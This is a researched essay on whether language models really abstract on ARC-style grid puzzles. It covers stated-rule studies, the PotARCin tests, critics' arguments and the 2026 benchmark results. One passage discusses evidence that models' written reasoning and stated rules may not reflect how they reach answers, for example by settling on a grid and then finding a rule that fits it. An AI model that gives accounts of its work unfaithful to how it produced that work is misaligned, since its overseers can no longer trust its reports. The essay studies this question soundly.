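Beger and colleagues also compared the words that people and models used in their rules. They made one list of words about objects, such as "shape", "rectangle", "line" and "cross", and another of words about the grid, such as "cell", "row", "column", "value", "neighbor" and "coordinate". For each list, a script counted the rules that contained at least one of its words. They compared 2,456 human rules and 914 model rules, all of which accompanied correct output grids.

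People were much more likely than the models to use an object word in their rules, and much less likely to use a grid word. Models used fewer object words in their unintended rules than in their intended ones, while people used about as many in both. In 13 of the 16 concept groups, people's rules were more likely than the models' rules to contain words for the concept being tested, such as "inside" or "enclose", though some of the differences were small.

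These counts fit the view that models paid more attention to cells and people to objects, but the formats could produce much of the difference. People looked at coloured pictures, while the models whose rules were counted read rows of digits, so words such as "value" and "index" were natural for the models but not for people. The researchers, who call the analysis preliminary, chose the words after reading the rules. Some words are also ambiguous. "Square" is on the object list, but a person may use it to mean a single cell.

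### When the rule is right and the grid is wrong

When given pictures, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The table shows both rates for each model on the 480 test inputs, at medium effort with Python.

| Model | Intended rule | Right grid | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% | 17.7 |
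| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% | 7.5 |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest, Claude's, has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 11 points.

o3's results without Python show the difference more clearly. It produced the right grid on 5.6% of inputs, but the published percentages imply that it stated the intended rule on about 30%. Allowing Python multiplied its grid score by five and raised its rate of intended rules by only about ten points. Python therefore seems to have helped mainly with reading exact positions and writing out the answer, which fits the perceptual mistakes described earlier.

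A solver that sees the grids only roughly can still state a rule such as "remove the highest and lowest shapes", but it must read every cell correctly to produce the right output grid. A low grid score on pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the concept. Still, o3 stated the intended rule on 57% of inputs with text and 40% with pictures, so unreliable vision also made rules harder to find.

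### Whether the stated rules can be trusted

The analysis assumes that a model's stated rule is related to how it produced the grid. To test this, the team checked whether each grid, right or wrong, followed the rule given with it. With text, 98% of o3's grids did, compared with 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. With pictures, the figures were 97%, 94% and 97%, in the same order.

This shows that the rules describe the grids, but not that the model used the rules to produce them. A model could settle on a grid during its hidden reasoning and then find a description that fits. Reading that reasoning might not resolve the question. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several experiments on reasoning models' written working. In one, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct working with incorrect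 or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. In another, 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to the strongest models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that an earlier critical study, by researchers at Apple, reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Melanie Mitchell, who took part in the ConceptARC study, said the generated text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning, so outsiders can't compare it with the stated rules. A more direct test would give a model new inputs on which its stated rule and the intended rule produce different grids. For example, if Claude picked a sparse shape on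 top of a stack, that would be good evidence that it was using density.

The rules also varied between runs. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times, without Python, on 48 of the text inputs. A model's three rules for the same input all received the same label only about 55% of the time.

| Model | Intended, average of three runs | Unintended, average of three runs | Same label in all three runs | Average agreement between two runs |
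|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.9% | 31.7% | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.0% | 19.4% | 54.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1% | 36.4% | 56.4% | 70.9% |

If each run had drawn its labels at random in these proportions, two runs would have agreed 42% to 47% of the time. The models were only somewhat more consistent than that. Some of the disagreement must come from the labelling, since two annotators labelled the same rule differently about 15% of the time. The overall rates were stable from run to run, so 27% is a reasonable estimate of how often o3 uses such rules. The label for a single puzzle is much less informative, because o3 may find the intended rule on the next attempt.

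o3 could find the intended rule on most inputs where it gave a different one. In its text runs, with or without Python and at either effort level, it stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 inputs (86%). Claude did so for 72% and Gemini for 68%, each with fewer runs, and the three models together covered 95%. At least one person stated the intended rule for 476 inputs (99%), but several people had attempted each one.

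The human data are also incomplete, because people gave a rule only after a right answer. No one knows how often they had the intended rule but made a mistake in the grid. Claude stated the intended rule for 30% of its wrong text grids. People must sometimes have had the intended rule when they got a grid wrong too, since many of their errors on ConceptARC were near misses. People also explained their answer after the software had accepted it, while the models wrote their rules without knowing whether the grid was right.

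Nobody has tested whether people would use some of the same shortcuts if they had to read rows of digits, where a fact such as "8 is the largest number here" would be as easy to see as a shape. Beger and colleagues accept that they might, but object to treating high scores on the digit version as proof that models reason with humanlike abstractions. That objection holds however people would behave. But comparing people and o3 on the digit version would show whether the 27% is due to o3 alone or partly to the format. The picture version doesn't settle this, even though 30% of o3's right answers there came with unintended or incorrect rules, because o3 could use Python to turn the pictures into numbers.

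### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the rule labelling on 2026 models, and Beger and colleagues say they tested no models newer than those in the study. It is therefore unknown whether the models that score above 95% on ARC state the intended rule more often than o3 did.

The closest later work is *PotARCin*, which three members of the same team published in September 2026. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, generally at low reasoning effort, on the 400 public training tasks of the original ARC. Instead of judging rules in words, they had each model use the rule in five ways:

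- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule.
- **Classification:** decide which of five input-output pairs follow the rule.
- **Constrained generation:** invent a new pair that follows it.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it.
- **Inversion:** find an input that would lead to a given output.

A program checks every answer. To meet the definition, the model's own program also has to work on about 250 stored examples and 50 newly generated ones. This test is stricter than a human label, because a rule that fits the demonstrations by coincidence will probably fail on some of these examples.

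The models produced the right grid on 63% to 89% of the tasks, but they passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar grid scores, but Gemini passed all five tests on 58% of the tasks and Claude on 38%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest grid score of the five models, 63%, but passed all five tests almost twice as often as MiniMax M2.5, which scored 73% on grids.

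Part of this drop occurs because passing five tests is harder than passing one, and part reflects variation between runs. The researchers retried 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Running each of the five tests once exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, while running a single test five times did so 20.2% of the time. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared from repetition alone, and using different tests added about five percentage points.

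The researchers also looked at tasks where a model wrote a correct program for the rule but got another test wrong. On ARC, the wrong answer matched the model's own program only 21% of the time. They conclude that models often contradict a rule they have correctly formalised. But each test began with a fresh prompt, so a frozen model had to work out the rule again from the demonstrations. Since o3 and its contemporaries often changed their rule between runs, some of these contradictions may be errors in inferring the rule again rather than in applying it.

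Every model did far worse on 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand, passing all five tests on between 1% and 8% of them. The public tasks have been online for years, so familiarity could explain part of the gap, but the team estimates that the new puzzles are also harder than the original ARC. The team did not run a formal human study. They gave each puzzle to two or three colleagues, who only had to produce the output grid, and kept the puzzle if at least one succeeded. We don't know how many people would pass all five tests.

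*PotARCin* also shows how much "the intended rule" depends on who writes it down. In one ARC task, each row of a 3×3 grid contains a single grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. Two research groups had written programs that generate more examples of this task. One kept to 3×3 grids, and the other allowed wider grids and divided each row into three regions. Both versions fit the demonstrations. Across the benchmark, the share of the models' programs that passed fell to about 3% when the paper's researchers tested them on examples from the broader generators. The researchers treat this as a flaw in the broader examples, because a solver would have no reason to infer such rules from the demonstrations.

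Researchers can also avoid relying on a model's own account by examining its internal activity. Mondorf and colleagues recorded this activity in Qwen3.5-27B just after it had processed the third demonstration of each of their 1,600 new ConceptARC tasks. They then measured how often two tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had more similar activity than two tasks with different operations. Chance would give 50%. In the middle layers, the figure reached 73%, and it was still 72% when they compared only tasks whose grids looked alike. Grouping the tasks by ConceptARC's own concepts instead gave 64%.

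This suggests that the model represents what happens to the objects in a puzzle, not only how the grid looks, even though it solved all ten test inputs on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. The researchers note that they have found only a correlation. They propose altering the model's internal activity to resemble that of a different operation and checking whether its answer changes to match.

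## The argument that models recognise patterns but do not abstract

Since 2023, critics have argued that language models match problems to patterns from their training and do not form rules that carry over to new cases. Much of the evidence came from ARC and ConceptARC, where people solved most of the puzzles and frozen models failed most of them. The strongest models have since closed that gap on text puzzles, and critics who once pointed to wrong answers now point to the unintended rules that accompany some correct ones.

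### What the critics mean by abstraction

Mitchell and colleagues define abstract reasoning as the ability to "induce a rule or pattern from limited data or experience" and apply it to new situations. A solver can therefore fail to find the rule or fail to apply it. The definition does not specify how limited the data or how new the situation must be.

Moskvichev and colleagues argue that a solver shows it has a particular concept, such as "inside and outside", by solving many puzzles that use the concept in different ways. They had reason to distrust success on a single kind of puzzle, because two of them had earlier tested programs that beat people on RAVEN, a set of computer-generated visual puzzles, and found evidence that the programs had not learned general concepts.

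Chollet defines intelligence, not abstraction, and his definition concerns learning. A system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had and how hard it is to generalise on those tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. Skill alone is not enough to show intelligence, because a developer can produce any amount of it by building in knowledge or supplying training data.

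To measure how hard a task is to generalise, Chollet compares two programs. E is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the examples, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on new inputs:

difficulty = H(S | E) / H(S)

H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | E) is the length of the shortest description of S given E. If S takes 400 bits to describe from scratch and 100 bits given E, the difficulty is 100/400, or 0.25. If E already handles the new inputs, the difficulty is zero. In the puzzle from the first section, "move everything down one row" is probably the shortest program that fits both demonstrations, and it also solves the test, so by this formula the puzzle has no generalisation difficulty. The formula does not count the work of finding that program.

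These definitions can lead to different judgements of the same model. A model that has practised on millions of ARC-like puzzles, then finds and applies the rule of a new one, meets Mitchell and colleagues' definition. Chollet would rate it below a person with the same score, because it needed far more practice. He also wrote that developers should not use a test built on core knowledge to benchmark AI systems with more extensive knowledge, which every large language model has. He treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, so his definition gives no yes-or-no answer to whether models abstract.

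### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gave the best-known account of what models do instead of abstracting. In Communications of the ACM in September 2023, he concluded that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". He argued that, unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model produces something that resembles its training text and fits the prompt, and that the result can look like reasoning.

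Kambhampati's evidence came from planning problems. GPT-4 produced correct plans for 30% of problems in Blocks World, a classic block-stacking exercise, which was more than earlier GPT models did. His team then disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the logic. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, while ordinary planning programs still solved the problems easily. Kambhampati inferred that GPT-4 had relied on familiar wording.

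He still recommended using the models to propose answers for an exact external program to check, which is roughly how Greenblatt's and Frieder's ARC systems work. He also warned about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but picked up cues from its questioner. If someone who knows the answer keeps prompting a model until it answers correctly, that person deserves much of the credit.

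"Approximate retrieval" is hard to test because it is unclear how approximate retrieval can be before it counts as abstraction. On the moving-shapes puzzle, a model might recall that exact puzzle, a similar one with moving shapes, or a general method of comparing positions before and after. People also use methods they learned earlier, so recalling the general method would not distinguish the model from a person. Kambhampati accepts that it is hard to tell whether a person or a machine is remembering a solution or working it out.

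His own test was to change the surface of a problem and keep its structure, which on ARC means replacing the digits with other symbols. In 2023, text-davinci-003 lost about half its score when the symbols changed, and GPT-5.2 later lost a little under a fifth. By this test, most of GPT-5.2's success on ARC does not depend on familiar symbols, but the test can't rule out that the model recalls more general solution methods.

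### The argument step by step

The original argument about ARC has four premises and a conclusion:

1. ARC tasks are new to the solver, so stored patterns cannot solve them.
2. A solver that has a concept can solve varied instances of it.
3. Models fail on instances that people solve.
4. The prompt, the encoding and the scoring do not explain the failures.
5. So the models lack the abstraction.

Moskvichev and colleagues made nearly this argument. They took the low accuracy of GPT-4 and two search programs to show "a lack of ability to generalize", and concluded from this that all three had failed to develop the abstractions that ARC tests.

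Inferring from a model's failures that it lacks an abstraction does not require the tasks to be new. Novelty explains why a good pattern matcher would do badly, and it lets a success count as evidence of abstraction. If ARC tasks have leaked into training data, the models' successes are therefore weaker evidence of abstraction, but their failures are at least as strong evidence that it is missing. GPT-4 failed most of the public tasks even though it may have seen some of them in training.

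### Whether the puzzles are new to the models

The public tasks have been online since 2019, and ARC Prize believes that the leading reasoning models have trained heavily on material like them. Testing on hidden tasks partly addresses this problem. Chen's winning entry in 2026 scored 91.25% on tasks that commercial developers have never received, so leaked answers can't explain its result.

A hidden task can still resemble tasks a system has practised on. Case and Danger explain that every ARC task has its own rule, which is meant to stop developers from coding the rules in advance and to leave ordinary machine learning with too few examples. But these rules combine a limited stock of ideas, such as symmetry, counting and containment, which a system can practise on other puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2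 public leaderboard. This was higher than the previous year's winning score, and the model is far too small to hold much general knowledge.

ARC assumes that every solver, human or model, has core knowledge, and it tests whether the solver can combine that knowledge in a new way. A model's familiarity with the basic ideas therefore doesn't make the test unfair. The objection is that a model needs less abstraction to solve the next puzzle if it has already practised most of the likely combinations than a person does who is seeing the format for the first time. We don't know how much less, because developers don't publish their training data.

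### Whether a solver with a concept always solves the puzzles

People also fail ConceptARC puzzles. On their first attempts they solved 73% overall and about 60% of those about order. Nobody concludes from this that they lack the concept of order, so the second premise can only mean that a solver with a concept will usually succeed.

Researchers may also expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while excusing people's errors. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this bias in connection with tests of grammar and calls it "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's 2013 term for judging nonhuman systems against an inflated picture of human ability.

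Moskvichev and colleagues describe many of people's wrong answers as near misses that showed a grasp of the concept, but they found the errors of GPT-4 and the search programs harder to categorise. They had some evidence for this distinction, since they had examined samples of the errors, and later studies support it for models of that period. In Tan and Motani's tests, most of GPT-4's failures came from a wrong rule. Opiełka and colleagues found that older children and adults often misapplied the right idea, while models tended to copy or merge grids.

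The distinction is weaker for reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4 stated the intended rule for 30% of its wrong answers on text puzzles, so it also often had the right idea but made a mistake. Researchers who give people credit for near misses should do the same for models.

### Whether models still fail where people succeed

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 33% of ConceptARC and people solved 91%. By 2025, o3 solved 77% of the text version in one attempt, slightly more than the 73% people solved. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, far above the average human scores on the public tasks. So the third premise is no longer true of the strongest models on grid puzzles written as text.

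The argument still holds in narrower forms. Smaller models do badly. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, for example, scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2025 tests, reasoning models that could not run code solved only about 4% to 8% of ConceptARC puzzles shown as pictures. The models in *PotARCin* passed all five tests of a rule on at most 58% of the public ARC tasks, though nobody has measured how people would do on those tests.

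Fixed weights can't be the reason GPT-4 failed, because GPT-6.2 is also frozen while it answers and scores higher. Training to reason at length, practice on similar puzzles and general improvements in the models could all have contributed to the rise in scores.

### Whether the test conditions explain the failures

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) object to treating a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, a mistake they call auxiliary oversight. A nervous student can fail an exam despite knowing the material, and they describe three factors outside the ability in question that can likewise make a model fail.

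One cause of failure is an extra demand in the task. Researchers can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or they can check which one it rates as more probable. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the two methods gave different results, and that checking the probabilities was often better at revealing that a model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Asking for a judgement had made the task harder. In another case, people had beaten models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

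The second factor is the amount of computation a model can do before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big. Given the same sentence, the same model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

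The third is interference between processes. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A network could already contain a general method while answers it had memorised earlier still spoiled its results on new sums. Its scores on new sums rose only later in training, when the memorised answers disappeared.

All three factors could apply to ARC. A solver has to write out as many as 900 cells exactly, which is an extra demand. The amount of computation also matters, since raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium lifted its ConceptARC score from 68% to 77%. Interference is more speculative. It might explain why some models did arithmetic on the colour codes, but those models may have had no spatial rule for the arithmetic to interfere with.

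The 2023 results do not all support the objection. A fuller prompt raised GPT-4's ConceptARC score from 19% to 33%, but unlike Lampinen's prompt it did not close the gap with people. Wang and colleagues had a computer run GPT-4's programs so that the model did not have to write out the grids, but for 51 of 100 tasks, none of its 64 proposed rules was correct. Mitchell and colleagues themselves wrote that other prompts or ways of presenting the grids might improve the results.

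The encoding is harder to judge. GPT-4 solved 46 of 50 puzzles when objects lay along the rows but one of 50 when they ran down the columns, so the way the text broke up objects clearly caused failures. Giving it a list of objects raised its score on a set of ARC tasks from 13 to 23 of 50. For Millière and Rathkopf, a factor is auxiliary only if it is conceptually separate from the ability the test measures. Writing digits meets that condition, because a solver can understand a rule and still miscopy a cell. Finding the objects may not meet it, because ARC partly tests whether a solver can see separate cells as one object. The gain from object lists therefore doesn't show whether they removed an unfair obstacle or did part of the abstracting for GPT-4.

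The objection also risks excusing any failure. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, but someone has to decide which conditions are ideal. If those conditions include sampling about 8,000 programs per task and checking them automatically, as Greenblatt did, even GPT-4o could solve half of a set of ARC tasks. Case and Danger make the related point that brute force with no intelligence could solve any task given unlimited time and computing power.

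### The newer argument about unintended rules

Once models matched people's scores, critics could no longer cite low scores as evidence that those models do not abstract. Beger and colleagues instead argue that a high score can overstate a model's ability to abstract. On the text puzzles, o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule with about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people.

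In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not robustly form abstractions. Beger and colleagues, whose team includes Mitchell, reach the more modest conclusion that accuracy can overestimate a model's "humanlike abstract reasoning". For the other 73% of its correct grids, o3 gave the intended rule, so the study is also evidence that o3 usually found the abstraction the designers had in mind.

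One objection is that a few demonstrations always fit many rules, so they can't show that the designer's rule is the right one. Beger and colleagues partly agree, since they don't count unintended rules as mistakes. But they point out that ARC assumes a preference for simple combinations of core-knowledge ideas over complex ones. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom shapes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and delete the first two. This fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong output for the test. A solver that preferred simple rules about objects would have avoided this mistake.

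However, what counts as simple depends on how the solver sees the puzzle. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to list the least frequent values in order and return the second smallest. That rule is strange to someone looking at coloured squares, but to a solver reading a row of digits, choosing the middle value is about as natural as choosing the middle position. No demonstration ruled it out, and Claude's answer was right.

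The strength of this objection depends on whether the model knows that the digits stand for colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think named the ARC colours without prompting, which suggests that some reasoning models recognise the format and so have reason to ignore the order of the digits. Even if the objection succeeds, Beger and colleagues' main point holds, because a high score does not establish humanlike abstraction.

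They tested only ConceptARC in this way, and they accept that the original ARC tasks may leave less room for shortcuts.

### Whether human concepts are the right standard

Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They judge competence by how general and flexible the method is. For example, a network that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum outside the table, but one that had learned a general method would be, even if no person adds that way.

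By this standard, the rules labelled "unintended" vary widely in quality. Gemini's border rule for "inside and outside" would work on many new grids, while Claude's density rule for stacked shapes would fail on some simple ones, so only Claude's is a good example of missing competence. The count would be fairer if researchers tested each rule on new grids instead of comparing it with the designer's wording.

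Answers that gave an unintended rule had the right grid much less often than answers that gave an intended one. This suggests that many of the unintended rules generalise poorly by any standard, human or not, even allowing for differences in difficulty.

Millière and Rathkopf also consider whether human cognition is the only possible standard, since language models learn from human text and people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they object to including the details of how people do something in the definition of the ability.

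By Chollet's definition of intelligence, a model with an unfamiliar method could score well if it acquired new skills efficiently. He does consider a human frame of reference necessary for measuring intelligence, because intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, and the only range we can assess meaningfully is tasks that matter to people. But this requirement concerns which tasks to use and leaves open how a system solves them.

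Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar reasoning can be valuable, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences. They still prefer human concepts because they think systems that work with people need to share people's abstractions to generalise as people expect and explain themselves clearly. This is a good practical reason to want humanlike abstraction, but it does not show that a model without it does not abstract.

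### The case that reasoning models do abstract

Mitchell and colleagues define abstract reasoning as finding a rule from limited data and applying it in a new situation. Each hidden ARC task gives a few examples of a rule and a new input, and GPT-6.2 solved more than 95% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The shortcuts that Beger and colleagues found could explain some of those answers but are unlikely to explain nearly all of them, because unintended rules often led to wrong grids. o3 also stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the ConceptARC inputs across its text runs, so it could usually find it, even when it used another rule.

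The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 are a harder test, since a solver gets no examples of the rules. ARC Prize reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt, who wrote the report, describes the model as turning unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It expressed the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of a game and plan moves.

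That is close to what critics had said models could not do. A model's written notes may not be what guides its behaviour, so the number of actions is better evidence, because a player that had misunderstood a game would waste moves. The count also bears on Chollet's definition, since a player's moves are its practice at a new game, and the model needed less practice than people did.

More reasoning also made the model cheaper to run. With the standard harness and the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098. At medium effort it scored 38.6% and cost $48,090, because it took more actions. If the model were only guessing, reasoning longer would be unlikely to reduce its actions that much.

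Frieder's agents, which use a model that runs on modest hardware, scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, although they learned about each game only from their context and their own files.

These results measure efficiency within a game, so they don't account for the practice a model had before it, and developers may have trained on similar games. GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on whether the software preserved the model's reasoning between moves. Millière and Rathkopf would probably call the loss of that reasoning an auxiliary factor, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

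### Where the two sides stood at the end of 2026

Chollet once attributed language models' failures to their frozen weights, but his position has since changed. In December 2024, in a post that Beger and colleagues quote, he called o3-preview's score "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". The model's weights stayed fixed during the test, so he was in effect accepting that a frozen model can adapt to a new puzzle.

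The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now says on its leaderboard page that the first two benchmarks measured "passive fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rather than use knowledge and skills learned earlier. The tests are passive because the solver receives all the information at the start. The foundation still thinks practice on similar tasks contributes to the scores, but it no longer treats inferring a rule from examples as the main thing AI lacks.

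According to Faisal, the ARC organisers said after the 2026 competition that frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once people have formalised them. They cited, among other examples, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. The foundation's definition of artificial general intelligence remains demanding, since a system would have to acquire any skill a person can, "as efficiently as a human can".

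Mitchell's team still questions what the scores mean. Beger and colleagues say their case for separating performance from competence also applies to newer models, although they have not labelled those models' rules. The distinction applies to any model, but we can't infer from it how large the gap between performance and competence is for GPT-6.2.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models almost always use the distinction to discount successes and seldom to excuse failures. Beger and colleagues partly meet this complaint in the ConceptARC study, where they also found that accuracy underestimated the models on tasks presented as pictures. They also cite Millière and Rathkopf in support of the distinction. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether to call the ability "humanlike".

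Case and Danger make a separate criticism. They argue that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data, and they favour combining networks with explicit symbolic programs. As evidence, they added their search program, which uses no neural network, to the previous year's winning neural system and raised the score to 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They also regard ARC as a test of the bare minimum of fluid intelligence, comparable to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits used as a beginner's exercise in machine vision.

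If ARC is that basic, a score near 100% shows only that a system meets a minimal standard, but a neural network that generalised poorly should still have failed to meet it. GPT-6.2 solved hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks without running code, so Case and Danger's view of neural networks fits the result only if the model's training covered most of what those tasks contain.
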